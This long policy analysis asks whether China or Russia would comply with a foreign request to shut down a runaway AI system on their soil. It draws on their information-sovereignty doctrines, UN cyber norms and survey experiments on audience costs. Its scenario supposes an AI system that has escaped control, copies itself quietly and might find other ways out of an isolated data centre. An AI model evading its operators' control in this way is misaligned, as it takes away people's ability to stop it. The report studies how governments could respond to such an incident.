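In American and European usage, cybersecurity mostly means protecting machines, networks and data. Russian officials prefer the term "information security", which also covers how information affects the people who receive it. Under this definition, threats include both malicious code in a power station and a foreign media campaign that turns citizens against their government.

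President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's first Information Security Doctrine in September 2000. It defines information security as the protection of Russia's national interests in the information sphere, which combine the interests of individuals, society and the state. The threats it lists include unauthorised access to computer systems and dependence on imported technology, as well as the manipulation of information and the displacement of Russian news media by foreign ones. Russia had already sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on information security in 1998.

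The second doctrine, which Putin approved in December 2016, deals more openly with foreign interference. It accuses the intelligence services of certain states of using psychological influence to destabilise other countries, and it describes a growing effort to erode traditional Russian values, above all among the young. It makes protecting Russia's sovereignty in the information space a policy goal and calls for states to treat each other as equal partners there. It also says that international law lacks adequate rules for this space, and Russia wants a UN treaty to fill that gap.

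This wider definition changes what A can safely do while it waits for an answer. As a public safety warning, A might publish its evidence, brief Russian-language journalists and urge the data centre's customers to protect themselves. Russian officials could mistake this for an information operation meant to frighten the population and put pressure on the president, which the 2016 doctrine would already have led them to expect. A government that wants Russia to comply therefore has a stronger reason than usual to raise the matter privately first.

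The Russian definition also makes any rule that binds both sides harder to accept. If A and Russia agreed to suspend each other's dangerous AI systems on request, Russia might ask A to shut down a chatbot because of what it tells Russian users about the war in Ukraine. A would say that the chatbot is working normally, but under the Russian definition it could still be a security threat. The agreement would therefore have to state explicitly that it covers only systems that their operators cannot control.

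Russia's "sovereign internet" law, which Putin signed in May 2019, gave the state some technical means of enforcing the doctrine. It requires network operators to install equipment that the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, supplies and can control remotely. If the government identifies a threat to the network's stability, security or integrity, Roskomnadzor can take over traffic routing. The bill's sponsors justified it by pointing to what they called the aggressive American cyber strategy of 2018. The equipment works at least partly, since Roskomnadzor used it to slow down Twitter in March 2021.

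The regulator could probably use the same powers to isolate a data centre and announce that it had countered a threat to the Russian network. Isolation would reduce the danger to A within hours, and Russian officials would not have to mention a foreign request. However, the servers would stay on, and a capable AI system might have other ways out.

Russia has also tried to write its doctrine into international law. It published a draft UN convention on international information security in 2011, and in 2023 it submitted a revised outline with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. The 2011 draft recognises each state's right to govern its own information space under national law, and it treats psychological campaigns against another state's population as a threat to peace. The 2023 outline also builds on sovereign equality and non-interference, and it would have states make and apply binding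 rules through the UN. Western governments have resisted such a treaty, partly because they expect authoritarian states to use it to justify censorship.

Russia's main worry about AI has been dependence. At a Moscow conference in November 2025, Putin argued that Russia must not rely critically on foreign AI systems and needed its own language models, which he treated as a question of national sovereignty and values. This suggests that the runaway system's origin would matter a great deal. If an American model were out of control on Russian servers, shutting it down would look like expelling an intruder, and Putin could present it as proof that he had been right. If the system were a Russian company's flagship, a foreign request to shut it down would look like an attempt to keep Russia dependent. The Chinese texts stress a country's right to choose its own AI, so the system's origin would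 probably matter in a similar way in China.

### Shared texts, different means

China and Russia have written much of their cyber sovereignty doctrine together. *China's Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) refers to a code of conduct for information security. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping in which China and Russia are the largest powers, submitted the code to the UN General Assembly in 2011 and revised it in 2015. States that adopt the voluntary code promise not to use information technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs or to undermine their political, economic and social stability. In its *Position Paper on China's Cooperation with the United Nations* (Kekenet), the Chinese government calls the code the first systematic document of its kind.

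Joint statements by the two presidents have gone further. In February 2022 they said that any attempt to limit their sovereign right to regulate their national segments of the internet was unacceptable. In May 2024 they opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI. A dispute between A and one of the two governments over a shutdown could therefore easily become a dispute with both. The statements might also help A, because if one government supported a request, the other would find it harder to dismiss the request as a Western plot.

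China and Russia still have different aims. China wants control at home, but it also wants to sell technology, set standards and lead international bodies, so its texts contain a good deal about open supply chains, data flows and help for developing countries. A shutdown that reassured foreign customers could serve its aims abroad. Russia's texts are mostly about threats, and its most distinctive proposals are a binding treaty and the ability to run its network separately from the rest of the world.

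China also has far greater means than Russia. It built filtering into its internet early, with a few state-owned operators controlling the international connections. Russia let thousands of private operators grow first and had to add its control equipment afterwards. In AI, Chinese companies make some of the world's strongest models and run them in large domestic data centres, while Russian developers are smaller and have trouble buying advanced chips. A shutdown request to China is therefore more likely to involve a world-class system that the government values. Russia would lose less computing capacity by complying, but it may be more suspicious of the request.

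### Duties that both governments have accepted

In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour online. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. One norm is that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online. Another is that states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious attack. They should also respond to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity from their own territory that targets another state's critical infrastructure, with due regard for sovereignty.

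China's October 2021 paper calls on states to observe and implement these norms, and the government takes some of the credit for the UN framework in China Daily's *China's Law-Based Cyberspace Governance in the New Era*. Russia sponsored a 2018 General Assembly resolution that repeated the norm on responding to requests. An official in either country could therefore describe compliance as consistent with the country's existing position.

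The norms fit a runaway AI system imperfectly. Only states and international organisations can commit internationally wrongful acts, so a system that no government controls may not be committing one. The norm on requests applies even when no state is at fault, but it covers only malicious activity that targets critical infrastructure. B's lawyers could therefore refuse a request by arguing that a program with no human attacker behind it, however dangerous, is not malicious in the ordinary sense. They could also argue that a program that is quietly copying itself has not yet affected critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

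China's own sentence on due diligence is broader than the UN's because it does not mention wrongful acts, malice or infrastructure. A would do better to quote China's wording to China than the UN's.

The United States and Britain would find this awkward, because neither accepts that due diligence is a binding rule of international law online. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should honour a duty that A denies having. A could respond by promising to treat a similar request from China in the same way. This would make the demand close to a reciprocal commitment, without requiring A to switch off any servers immediately.

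In 2021 a second UN expert group said that an affected state should notify the state from which the activity comes. The notified state should acknowledge receipt, which does not imply that it agrees with the claims, and make reasonable efforts to help establish what happened. It should also take reasonable and proportionate steps, within its capacity, to end harmful activity covered by the norm. B's government could reply to A within minutes, start its own investigation and cut the power based on its own findings. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of official contacts for cyber incidents. China wants to use the Global Mechanism, a UN forum on information technology and security that began in 2026, to strengthen communication between states.

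The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, combines international cooperation with protections for sovereignty. Russia launched the negotiations, and both Russia and China signed the treaty in October 2025. Article 5 requires parties to carry out their obligations in keeping with sovereign equality, territorial integrity and non-intervention. Under the same article, the treaty gives no state the right to exercise jurisdiction on another's territory or to perform functions there that are reserved for the local authorities. The UN conventions on organised crime and corruption contain very similar articles, so these protections are a standard condition of agreement rather than a Russian or Chinese invention.

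The treaty would probably do little for A in an emergency. Its offences require a person who acts intentionally, and a loss-of-control incident may not involve one. A state may also refuse legal assistance that it thinks would prejudice its sovereignty or security. But Article 5 would be a useful model for an AI agreement. A would lose nothing by accepting a clause that lets only B's own engineers physically shut down the servers, since A wants the servers off and does not need to send its own people to do it.

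### Which requests could an official accept?

A public demand from a rival would conflict most with these doctrines. Xi's objection to one party calling the shots and the 2026 paper's rejection of unilaterally imposed rules both apply to it almost word for word, and a threat of chip sanctions would add a unilateral coercive measure. Under international law, a request without a threat is not intervention, but Chinese officials have used the concept more loosely. *Authoritarian States and the Architecture of Global Governance* (Bae, 2026) quotes China's 2018 report to the UN's human rights review, which described a request to release detained people as interference in China's judicial sovereignty. AI safety is a less sensitive subject than political prisoners, but the example shows that a government can describe even a bare request as interference.

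A joint request would be much easier to reconcile with the official texts. Both the December 2021 paper and the 2023 initiative contain the phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", and Russia's 2016 doctrine refers to equal partnership. A Chinese spokesperson could announce that the two governments had exchanged information on an equal footing, that China has always held that AI must remain under human control, and that the Chinese authorities had suspended a system while experts from both countries examined it. All of this would restate existing policy. The main difficulty would be holding extensive consultations in the few hours available.

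The comity and reciprocity passage, the demand for equal rules for all countries and Xi's criticism of states that seek absolute security at others' expense all support a reciprocal request, as does Russia's insistence on equality. If A suspended a comparable system at home, an official in Beijing or Moscow could fairly deny that their country had accepted a lower rank. Neither government's texts require A to do this, though, and a promise of future equal treatment might be enough.

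In a multilateral request, which states take part matters more than how many. China would see a call from thirty of A's allies as small-circle governance. A request made through the UN would have the strongest doctrinal support, because nearly every Chinese text since 2010 and every version of the Russian treaty gives the UN a leading role. But China and Russia can each veto a Security Council order, which gives them good reason to favor the UN. Their support for it is therefore weak evidence that they would obey an order they had voted against, though it is better evidence that they could accept one they had helped to write.

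In each case the official would still need a lawful domestic decision and a believable technical reason. The doctrines make it fairly easy to say that Chinese or Russian authorities acted on their own judgment, but very hard to say that they obeyed a foreign request.

### A real constraint or a convenient excuse?

On one view, these doctrines bind the leaders who proclaim them. Officials, officers and citizens have heard for years that foreigners may not direct what happens on the nation's networks, so a leader who allows it is in effect breaking a promise. Russia has also spent money and political effort on its sovereign internet, which a government would be unlikely to do for a slogan. On the other view, leaders act on their interests and cite the principle afterwards. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine twenty days after the February 2022 joint statement. It also cooperated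 with foreign requests when doing so served its interests, as in January 2022, when it arrested members of the REvil ransomware group after American requests.

Both kinds of evidence have a weakness. The Russian equipment also helps to censor Russians, so the government would have wanted it whatever it thought about sovereignty. The invasion shows that the principle does not restrain Russia abroad, but a state that violates others' sovereignty may still protect its own. The invasion is therefore weak evidence of whether being seen to take orders would hurt Putin at home.

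Bae offers more systematic evidence from 10,568 speeches given between 1946 and 2022 in the UN General Debate, where states set out their views each September. In one test, she measured words connected with sovereignty as a share of each speech, and found that autocracies used them consistently more often than democracies. Her word list for that test includes "border", "independence" and "self", so some of the gap may come from the subjects countries had to talk about.

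In another test, Bae examined what states associated with "sovereignty", using a word embedding model. Such a model learns from a large body of text to represent words as points in space, with words used in similar contexts close together. She measured how near each speech was to "sovereignty" combined with a second word. With other factors held constant, democracies' speeches were 0.44 standard deviations further from "sovereignty" and "territory" combined than autocracies' speeches were. When the second word was "Westphalia", shorthand for the old idea of states free from outside interference, the gap was 0.41. Autocracies seem to talk about sovereignty in more territorial terms, and this is the sense that matters for a data centre. However, the method can't show what a speaker meant, and a speech about a border war would also score as close.

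The most direct test of the two views is whether leaders invoke sovereignty more when they feel threatened, as they should if it is an excuse. Bae measured perceived risk by counting words about danger and uncertainty in the same speech. She suggests in her abstract that autocracies in general invoke sovereignty more as perceived risk rises, but her results support this only for military dictatorships and monarchies. Civilian dictatorships, the group that China's party-led government most resembles, use the word more than democracies do when perceived risk is low, but her coefficients imply that their use falls slightly as risk rises.

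The estimated gap between civilian dictatorships and democracies is small. In speeches with typical risk scores, it is about one extra mention per 10,000 words, or one in every five speeches of 2,000 words. A count of danger words also does not measure whether a leader faced a real threat. Still, a steady habit of such mentions fits a standing commitment somewhat better than an argument leaders use to protect themselves in a crisis. The habit could also be routine, and speeches to foreign diplomats cannot show whether anyone at home would punish a leader for departing from them.

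If B's leader believes A's warning and fears only the reaction at home, the two views lead to much the same advice, because a leader who wants to agree can use even an excuse. The advice differs once the leader has refused. If the doctrine is a real constraint, A should rewrite the request in terms B has already endorsed and send it again. If it is an excuse, better wording won't help, and A has to find out whether B doubts the evidence, wants to keep the system or expects something in return.

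## Survey experiments: do citizens punish leaders who back down?

Survey experiments are a more direct test than official texts of whether citizens would punish a leader. Most measure the audience cost of backing down from a public threat, so they apply best to a leader of B who vows to keep the servers running and then switches them off.

Many later researchers have copied the experiment that the political scientist Michael Tomz designed for *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). His American respondents read that one country had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied whether the attacker was a dictatorship or a democracy, whether it wanted power and resources or was pursuing an old feud, whether its military was strong or weak, and whether its victory would hurt American interests.

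He then split the respondents at random into five groups. In one group's scenario, the president stayed out of the conflict. In the other four, the president got involved and then backed down after making a verbal threat, displaying force, using force without American casualties, or using force with American casualties. Respondents said whether they approved of how the president had handled the situation, and how strongly.

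Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, reproduce Tomz's results beside their own from China. After an empty verbal threat, the share of Americans who disapproved was 16 percentage points higher than when the president stayed out. The share who approved was 12 points lower, and the neutral share 4 points lower. Disapproval rose by the same 16 points after a display of force, by 23 points after a use of force, and by 32 points if there were American casualties. This broadly supports Fearon's assumption that the audience cost grows as a leader escalates. B's leader would probably lose less support by breaking a single vow than by surrounding the data centre with soldiers and then backing down.

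Backing down raised disapproval whichever details people read, by 26 points when the attacker's victory would not affect the United States and by 16 points when it would hurt American interests. Staying out probably annoyed more people when American interests were at stake, so backing down could add less disapproval. Breaking a vow may likewise hurt B's leader less if the public would dislike every available option.

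### Broken threats and the dislike of threats

Citizens may disapprove of a president who threatens force and then backs down for breaking the threat, for making it, or for both. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) separated these reactions with an experiment that also included a president who stayed out and one who carried out the threat. Inconsistency can't explain any approval the president loses by carrying out the threat instead of staying out, and Kertzer and Brutger call this loss a belligerence cost. The further loss from backing down instead of following through is the inconsistency cost.

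They measured approval on a seven-point scale. The president who backed down scored 1.36 points lower than the one who stayed out, and this difference is the sum of the two costs:

1.36 = 0.56 (belligerence) + 0.80 (inconsistency)

About two-fifths of the apparent punishment for failing to carry out a threat was therefore a reaction to the confrontation itself. The belligerence figure covers both threatening force and using it, so it does not measure how people feel about a threat alone.

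Neither penalty applies to a leader of B who has kept quiet, so Tomz's 16 points are not an estimate of the support such a leader would lose by complying. The experiments do not measure how much support a leader loses by giving way, because no foreign state in these stories demands something and gets it. But they suggest that defiance can also reduce a leader's support, at least among people who dislike confrontation.

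*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* (2024) describes a repeat of this experiment in seven democracies, with about 3,000 people in each. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, ran the surveys at the same time and kept the story almost identical, changing "president" to the leader's local title. The table shows the differences in approval on the seven-point scale. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

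| Sample | Backing down, compared with staying out | Carrying out the threat, compared with staying out | Backing down, compared with carrying out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Kertzer and Brutger | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |
| United States, repeat | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
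| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| All seven countries | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |

Leaders who backed down lost approval in all seven countries. The combined loss was 0.66 points, a moderate effect equal to about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). In the United States, the loss was less than half the size of the original effect.

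Inconsistency also lowered approval everywhere, but reactions to belligerence varied in both size and direction. Germans and Israelis punished leaders who threatened and used force, while Indians and Nigerians rewarded them. Americans punished such a president in the original study but rewarded one in the repeat. The researchers suggest that American involvement in the war in Ukraine may have made intervention more popular, though they stress that they can't be sure. A government therefore can't assume that its citizens would still react as they did in a survey a few years ago.

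Part of the variation comes from how hawkish people are, meaning how ready they are to support the use of force, scored from 1 to 5. The estimates imply that, compared with staying out, carrying out a threat loses a leader about 0.5 points among the most dovish people and gains 0.9 among the most hawkish. Backing down instead of following through loses about 0.4 points among the most dovish and 1.35 among the most hawkish. If B's leader depends on hawkish supporters, vowing defiance will be most tempting, but breaking that vow will also do the most damage.

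### Reputation or competence?

Tomz and many later researchers think citizens punish empty threats because they care about their country's reputation. Drawing on experiments he ran with Nicholas Sambanis, Nomikos (2019) argues in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* that citizens mostly care about whether the leader is competent, meaning able to get the outcome citizens want or expect.

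In one test, researchers told some Americans about an empty threat by their own president and others about one by a foreign leader. Respondents disapproved of leaders who backed down, whatever their nationality. A general dislike of inconsistent politicians would explain this better than concern for the nation's honour, which would give Americans no reason to mind a foreign leader's broken threat.

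The second problem is that a short scenario leaves people guessing why the leader acted. A president who backs down may have learned something about the enemy or may have lost their nerve. To address this, Nomikos and Sambanis told respondents whether Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When respondents expected success, they thought less of a president who stayed out, so backing down led to a smaller additional loss of approval. Nomikos attributes a 28% drop in approval to perceived incompetence and a much smaller drop to inconsistency.

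So the audience cost depends partly on what citizens know. If B's own engineers say publicly that the AI system is out of control, people may think a leader who breaks a vow to refuse has learned the facts and acted on them. If the only evidence comes from A, they are more likely to think the leader lost a contest with A. Preparing a credible domestic assessment could therefore help even a leader who made that vow too soon.

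### China

Li and Chen ran Tomz's experiment in China with 1,037 people in February 2014 and 2,224 in October. An online research firm recruited them from a panel whose members tend to be younger, better educated and more urban than the population. With both rounds combined, disapproval was 12 points higher after an empty verbal threat than when the government stayed out. The difference was only 5.6 points in February, which could be due to chance, and 14 points in October.

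With just over 600 people in each of the two combined groups, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the increases in disapproval of 12 points in China and 16 in the United States may not really differ. In the United States, most of the added disapproval matched a fall in approval, while in China most of it matched a fall in neutral answers. Approval in China fell by only 4.3 points, which could also be due to chance, so the government there seems to have lost undecided people more than supporters.

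Disapproval did not rise steadily with escalation either. It rose by 7.5 points after a display of force, 6.8 after a use of force without casualties and 13 if Chinese soldiers had been hurt or killed. Li and Chen suggest that some people rewarded the government for showing its strength, even though it then backed down. If so, a Chinese leader could perhaps make a show of resisting a shutdown request, then comply, and lose no more support than after a verbal threat alone.

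Averaged over all four ways of backing down, disapproval rose by 11 points among people outside the Communist Party and 6.3 points among members. Li and Chen think this casts doubt on the idea that regime insiders hold the leadership to account, but their evidence is weak. Only 161 party members read that the government had stayed out, so the margin of error on the 6.3 points is roughly 8 points, and the gap between members and non-members could easily be chance. The survey also sampled ordinary party members from an online panel, not the senior officials who might remove a leader in Weeks's theory.

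Li and Chen worried that a story about rescuing an invaded country suited the United States better than China, whose government officially opposes intervention. In May 2015 they instead asked 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission that failed in every version of the story. China either stayed out, took part as promised, promised troops and never sent them, or sent troops and withdrew them halfway. Compared with staying out, disapproval was 7.3 points higher when China never sent the promised troops, 10 points higher when it withdrew them, and not measurably different when it kept its promise.

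This result may be the most useful of the three rounds because it concerns a promise to cooperate rather than a threat. If B had publicly agreed in advance to suspend any AI system that escaped control, refusing A's request would break that promise and incur the audience cost. However, the peacekeeping story involved no demand from a rival, and a nationalist public might forgive a broken promise more readily if keeping it meant obeying a rival.

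In an open question, 62% of respondents who disapproved of China's retreat and gave a valid reason mentioned its international reputation or credibility. One wrote that a country which goes back on its word loses the world's trust. This supports the reputation theory against Nomikos. But these answers are weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because people often don't know why they hold an opinion, and an appeal to national honour sounds better than a vague dislike of politicians who change course.

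Other experiments found audience costs in China, including one by Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two experiments, one with a hypothetical crisis and one that reminded people of selected recent events. Both concerned China's territorial and maritime disputes, which resemble a conflict over servers on Chinese soil more than the invasion of a distant country does. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government didn't carry out.

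The exact wording of a defiant speech could therefore matter a great deal for B's leader. Citizens could easily check "No foreign power will ever switch off this data centre" against what happens next. "We will defend our sovereignty by every necessary means" is vague enough that the leader could say it on the same evening that B's own engineers cut the power. Weiss and Dafoe's result suggests that this might even gain support. Still, their respondents judged a government that talked tough and then did nothing, and one that then did what its rival wanted might look much worse.

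### Russia, and whether people answer freely

Russia is a harder test because a single leader dominates the state, and Weeks did not expect audience costs in such regimes. Smetana (2025) nonetheless found in *Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes* that Russians disapproved of empty threats to use military force. The effect was significantly stronger among opponents of the leadership than among its supporters.

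This does not contradict Weeks, because people who disapprove may still lack the means to punish the leader. Smetana's result also shows that an average can be misleading. Suppose 80% of people in a hypothetical country support the leader, and a broken vow raises disapproval by 5 points among supporters and 25 points among opponents. The average rise is 9 points, but more than half of it comes from people who already opposed the leader.

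Supporters may react less because they trust that the leader had a good reason. They may also be more reluctant to tell a pollster they disapprove, or some respondents may only claim to support the leader. Marquardt, Reuter and colleagues found ambiguous evidence that polls had overstated President Vladimir Putin's popularity.

Li and Chen think their respondents answered fairly openly. In the first two rounds, about 41% disapproved of the government's actions and 33% approved, which would be surprising if people were too frightened to criticise it. They also point to earlier surveys in China on more sensitive subjects, including corruption and democratic values. But criticising an imaginary government decision is safer than criticising a real one, so their argument is stronger for answers in the experiment than for what people would say about real decisions.

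In their appendix, Weiss and Dafoe consider whether self-censorship weakened the effects they measured. Random assignment only partly solves this problem. Suppose disapproval really rises from 40% to 56%, but a quarter of the people who disapprove hide it in both groups. The survey then records a rise from 30% to 42%, or 12 points instead of 16. Fear of this kind would make the audience cost look smaller than it is, but wouldn't create one where none exists. This example assumes that people in both groups are equally reluctant to criticise the government. If people feel less free to criticise a government that has just threatened war, the survey will understate the effect by more.

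### How foreigners see the cost

A government that makes a shutdown request has to guess how complying would affect B's leader at home. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans in October 2025 to make a related guess. In the scenario, set in 2035, a foreign country objects to an American military base in a neighbouring state. The foreign country's leader either says nothing or threatens to remove the base by force. The United States keeps the base, and the foreign leader does nothing.

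Fewer of the Americans expected the leader's own people to approve after the empty threat. The share was 27.1 percentage points lower if the country was a democracy and 30.0 points lower if it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A threat also made the Americans more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 points for the dictatorship.

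Takei and colleagues conclude that Americans correctly perceive other countries' audience costs. Experiments in China and Russia suggest that their respondents were right about the direction, but the survey asked about an imaginary country, so there was no true figure to compare with their guesses. The size they guessed looks doubtful, because they expected approval in a dictatorship to fall by 30 points, whereas Li and Chen measured a fall of about 4 in China after a verbal threat. The two studies' stories and questions differed too much for an exact comparison. Still, the Americans may have been imagining how they would react themselves, which is consistent with Nomikos's finding that Americans dislike empty threats by any country's leader.

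If officials in A make the same mistake, they may give up on a request that B's leader could have accepted. But people who believe that even a dictator can lose support at home should more easily see why A might offer B a dignified way to comply.

### From a military threat to a data centre

There is now fairly strong evidence that citizens disapprove of broken threats. Survey experiments found this in seven democracies, a one-party state and a personalist regime, though all of them used hypothetical scenarios. A leader of B who publicly vows to resist a shutdown and then complies should expect to lose some approval, but how much is far less certain.

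The loss could be smaller than in Tomz's story. His president abandoned an invaded country, while B's leader would break the vow in order to prevent a disaster. If people judge leaders by outcomes, as Nomikos argues, many should forgive that. But the loss could also be larger, because the servers are on citizens' own territory, whereas an attack on a distant country may matter little to most of them. The vow would also probably be popular to begin with, unlike Eden's ultimatum over Suez.

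Using an imaginary crisis may matter less than it seems. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) repeated several experiments and found no evidence that presenting a situation as hypothetical substantively changed the results. Adding detail, however, made the effects smaller. People would hear many details about a real shutdown, such as what the AI system did, who owned the data centre and which hospitals lost power, so a broken promise might have a smaller effect than in a survey.

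Disapproval also has to reach the leader in a form that matters. Of the people who disapproved in Li and Chen's first round, 52.3% said they would forward critical posts online, 22.6% said they would write comments themselves, and 23.9% said they would do nothing. Li and Chen argue that the Chinese government takes online anger seriously because it can lead to street protests. That is plausible, but a stated willingness to share a post doesn't show that people would protest, let alone that they could remove anyone from office.

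Leaders also do not know how the public will react. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy professionals and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The professionals consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If B's leader makes a similar mistake, the leader will overestimate how much support they would lose by cooperating with A, and that overestimate will affect the decision.

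The largest gap remains the leader who has promised nothing and faces a demand from abroad. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager 2016) comes closer to this case because it varied what the foreign leader said. Americans in the experiment judged how a president handled a dispute with another state over something the two could divide. In some of the conflicts, approval depended on whether the division was fair. When the foreign leader used aggressive language, the president gained less approval from compromise and more from war. This did not require the president to have broken a promise. A hostile demand can therefore reduce what B's leader gains from agreeing, even if the terms are the same.

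## Survey experiments: is the objection to the foreign source or to the act?

Gottfried and Trager found that an aggressive demand can make a compromise less attractive, but B's citizens might dislike a shutdown whoever proposed it. If they would object even to their own government's idea, B's leader loses support for switching off something people value, and changing the sender achieves little. If they would accept the idea from their own government, the loss comes from A's involvement, and a different kind of request could avoid it.

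An experiment that separated the two would need four groups. In an invented example, 65% approve when nobody has asked for a shutdown and the government leaves the system running, and 60% approve when it cuts the power on its own initiative. After a demand from A, 70% approve if the government refuses and 45% if it complies. The shutdown therefore loses the leader 5 points when it is B's own idea and 25 points when it is A's:

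25 = 5 (the act) + 20 (the foreign source)

The foreign demand makes complying 15 points less popular and refusing 5 points more popular. A request that did not look foreign could therefore reduce this leader's 25-point penalty for complying rather than refusing by up to 20 points, but the other 5 would remain whoever sent it.

None of the experiments below concerns an AI system, and most of them cover only part of this design.

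### The same proposal from a different author

People tend to think less of a proposal when they believe an adversary made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. At the end of the Cold War, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. When the plan was attributed to President Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it would favour the United States or treat both sides equally. This fell to 80% when it was attributed to unnamed policy analysts, and to 44% when it was attributed to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Respondents were more suspicious of the Soviet proposal even though the plan required both countries to disarm.

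Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) used real peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. They report that in their first study, Israeli Jews thought less of an Israeli-written plan if they believed it was Palestinian. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had proposed it.

The second study also showed that people can distrust their own government in the same way. Israel had a dovish government, and Jewish hawks, unlike Jewish doves, thought a proposal attributed to it was relatively bad for their own people and good for the adversary. If hawks in B already consider their leader soft, they may dislike a shutdown even when the leader announces it as B's own decision.

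Maoz and colleagues also examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. B's citizens might take "temporary suspension" to mean a few days if their own ministry used the phrase, but much longer if A did.

It can be reasonable to trust a proposal less because it comes from a rival. Suppose B's citizens think there is a 50% chance that the AI system is dangerous. They believe A would be 90% likely to demand a shutdown if the system were dangerous, but also 60% likely if it were harmless, because A would like to damage B's industry. A's demand should then raise their estimate of the danger only to 60%. If they think B's own engineers would be 90% likely to call for a shutdown if the system were dangerous and only 5% likely if it were harmless, a call from the engineers should raise it to about 95%.

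Giving B evidence that its own experts can check should therefore remove part of the source effect. It would not reduce the objections of citizens who accept that the danger is real but still hate to see their government obey A. Kai Quek has tested directly for this second reaction, called the provocation effect, and his work with Alastair Iain Johnston includes an American threat to China.

### American criticism in China

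A foreign warning about a runaway AI system is also a criticism, because it implies that the country has lost control of the system. Experiments on foreign criticism are therefore useful, even though none of them includes a request for a shutdown.

Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. One group read no criticism, and the other two read that a spokeswoman for the United States or the African Union had criticised women's rights in China and said the government must improve them. The American criticism reduced people's grievances about women's rights by about 6.6 percentage points and their willingness to sign a petition for improvements by about 7.7 points. The same criticism from the African Union had no measurable effect. The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride.

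But the African Union didn't persuade anyone either. In 100 interviews that accompanied the survey, many people thought its concern was genuine but dismissed it as hypocritical. A neutral sender may therefore spare B's leader a backlash without convincing the public that there is any danger.

Those who had read criticism later saw another sentence, in which the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government rather than the Chinese people. The effect of the American criticism then disappeared. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the same people were answering a second time and all of them saw the extra sentence. Still, it suggests that people were defending their nation more than their rulers. Blaming B's government would hardly help B's leader, but A could blame the AI system instead.

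Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, studied foreign criticism over a hazard that had crossed borders. In June 2021, 1,163 Chinese internet users chose which of three articles they would like to read: one on American criticism of China's response to COVID-19, one on vaccinations for foreign students, or one on monster films. Regardless of their choice, they then received either the criticism or the film article at random. In the criticism article, the US Secretary of State accused China of concealing the outbreak and letting the virus spread around the world.

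The criticism had almost no effect on the 397 people who had wanted to read it. Among the other 766, who were more nationalist on average, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8 points. It barely changed what they thought of China's handling of the virus. More surprisingly, it raised their support for independent inquiries into that handling, including one by the United Nations, by 5 to 6 points.

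Gruffydd-Jones suggests that the article may have made these people more worried about the virus, or that they wanted an inquiry to prove their government right. B's leader could use either motive by rejecting A's accusation, announcing B's own investigation and suspending the AI system while the investigators work.

The effects may be somewhat larger than the experiment shows, because even people who received the film article had seen the critical headline. People had also had more than a year to settle their opinions about COVID-19. Most would have no firm opinion about an AI system that had just escaped control, so a foreign warning could change their views more, in either direction.

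A real event produced a similar reaction. *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China* examines Chinese opinion around the time of President Barack Obama's 2011 meeting with the Dalai Lama. The meeting made people more likely to say that China was democratic. The comparison can't rule out the effects of other events in those weeks, but it suggests that the backlash doesn't occur only in response to invented stories.

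### Sanctions in India and Russia

A might back its request with a threat of sanctions. Liou (2024), in *Three Essays on the Initiation and Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, tested how 1,076 Indians reacted to such a threat. All read about India's 2019 citizenship law, which opened citizenship to irregular migrants from three neighbouring countries but excluded Muslims. One randomly chosen group also read that the European Union had threatened to cut aid and restrict Indian exports unless India reversed the law, and that the Indian government had accused the EU of meddling in India's domestic affairs.

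The people who read about the threat became less sympathetic to the EU's cause. On scales from 0 to 10, they scored 0.36 points lower on agreement that everyone is equal before the law, 0.40 lower on support for allowing immigrants into India, and 0.32 lower on sympathy for people protesting against the law. Their support for a pro-government demonstration did not rise significantly.

The effects appeared among people who were critical of the government or neutral towards it, not among its strong supporters. If the same held in B, a threat could lose A some of its existing allies, because critics of B's government may include many people who would otherwise welcome a shutdown.

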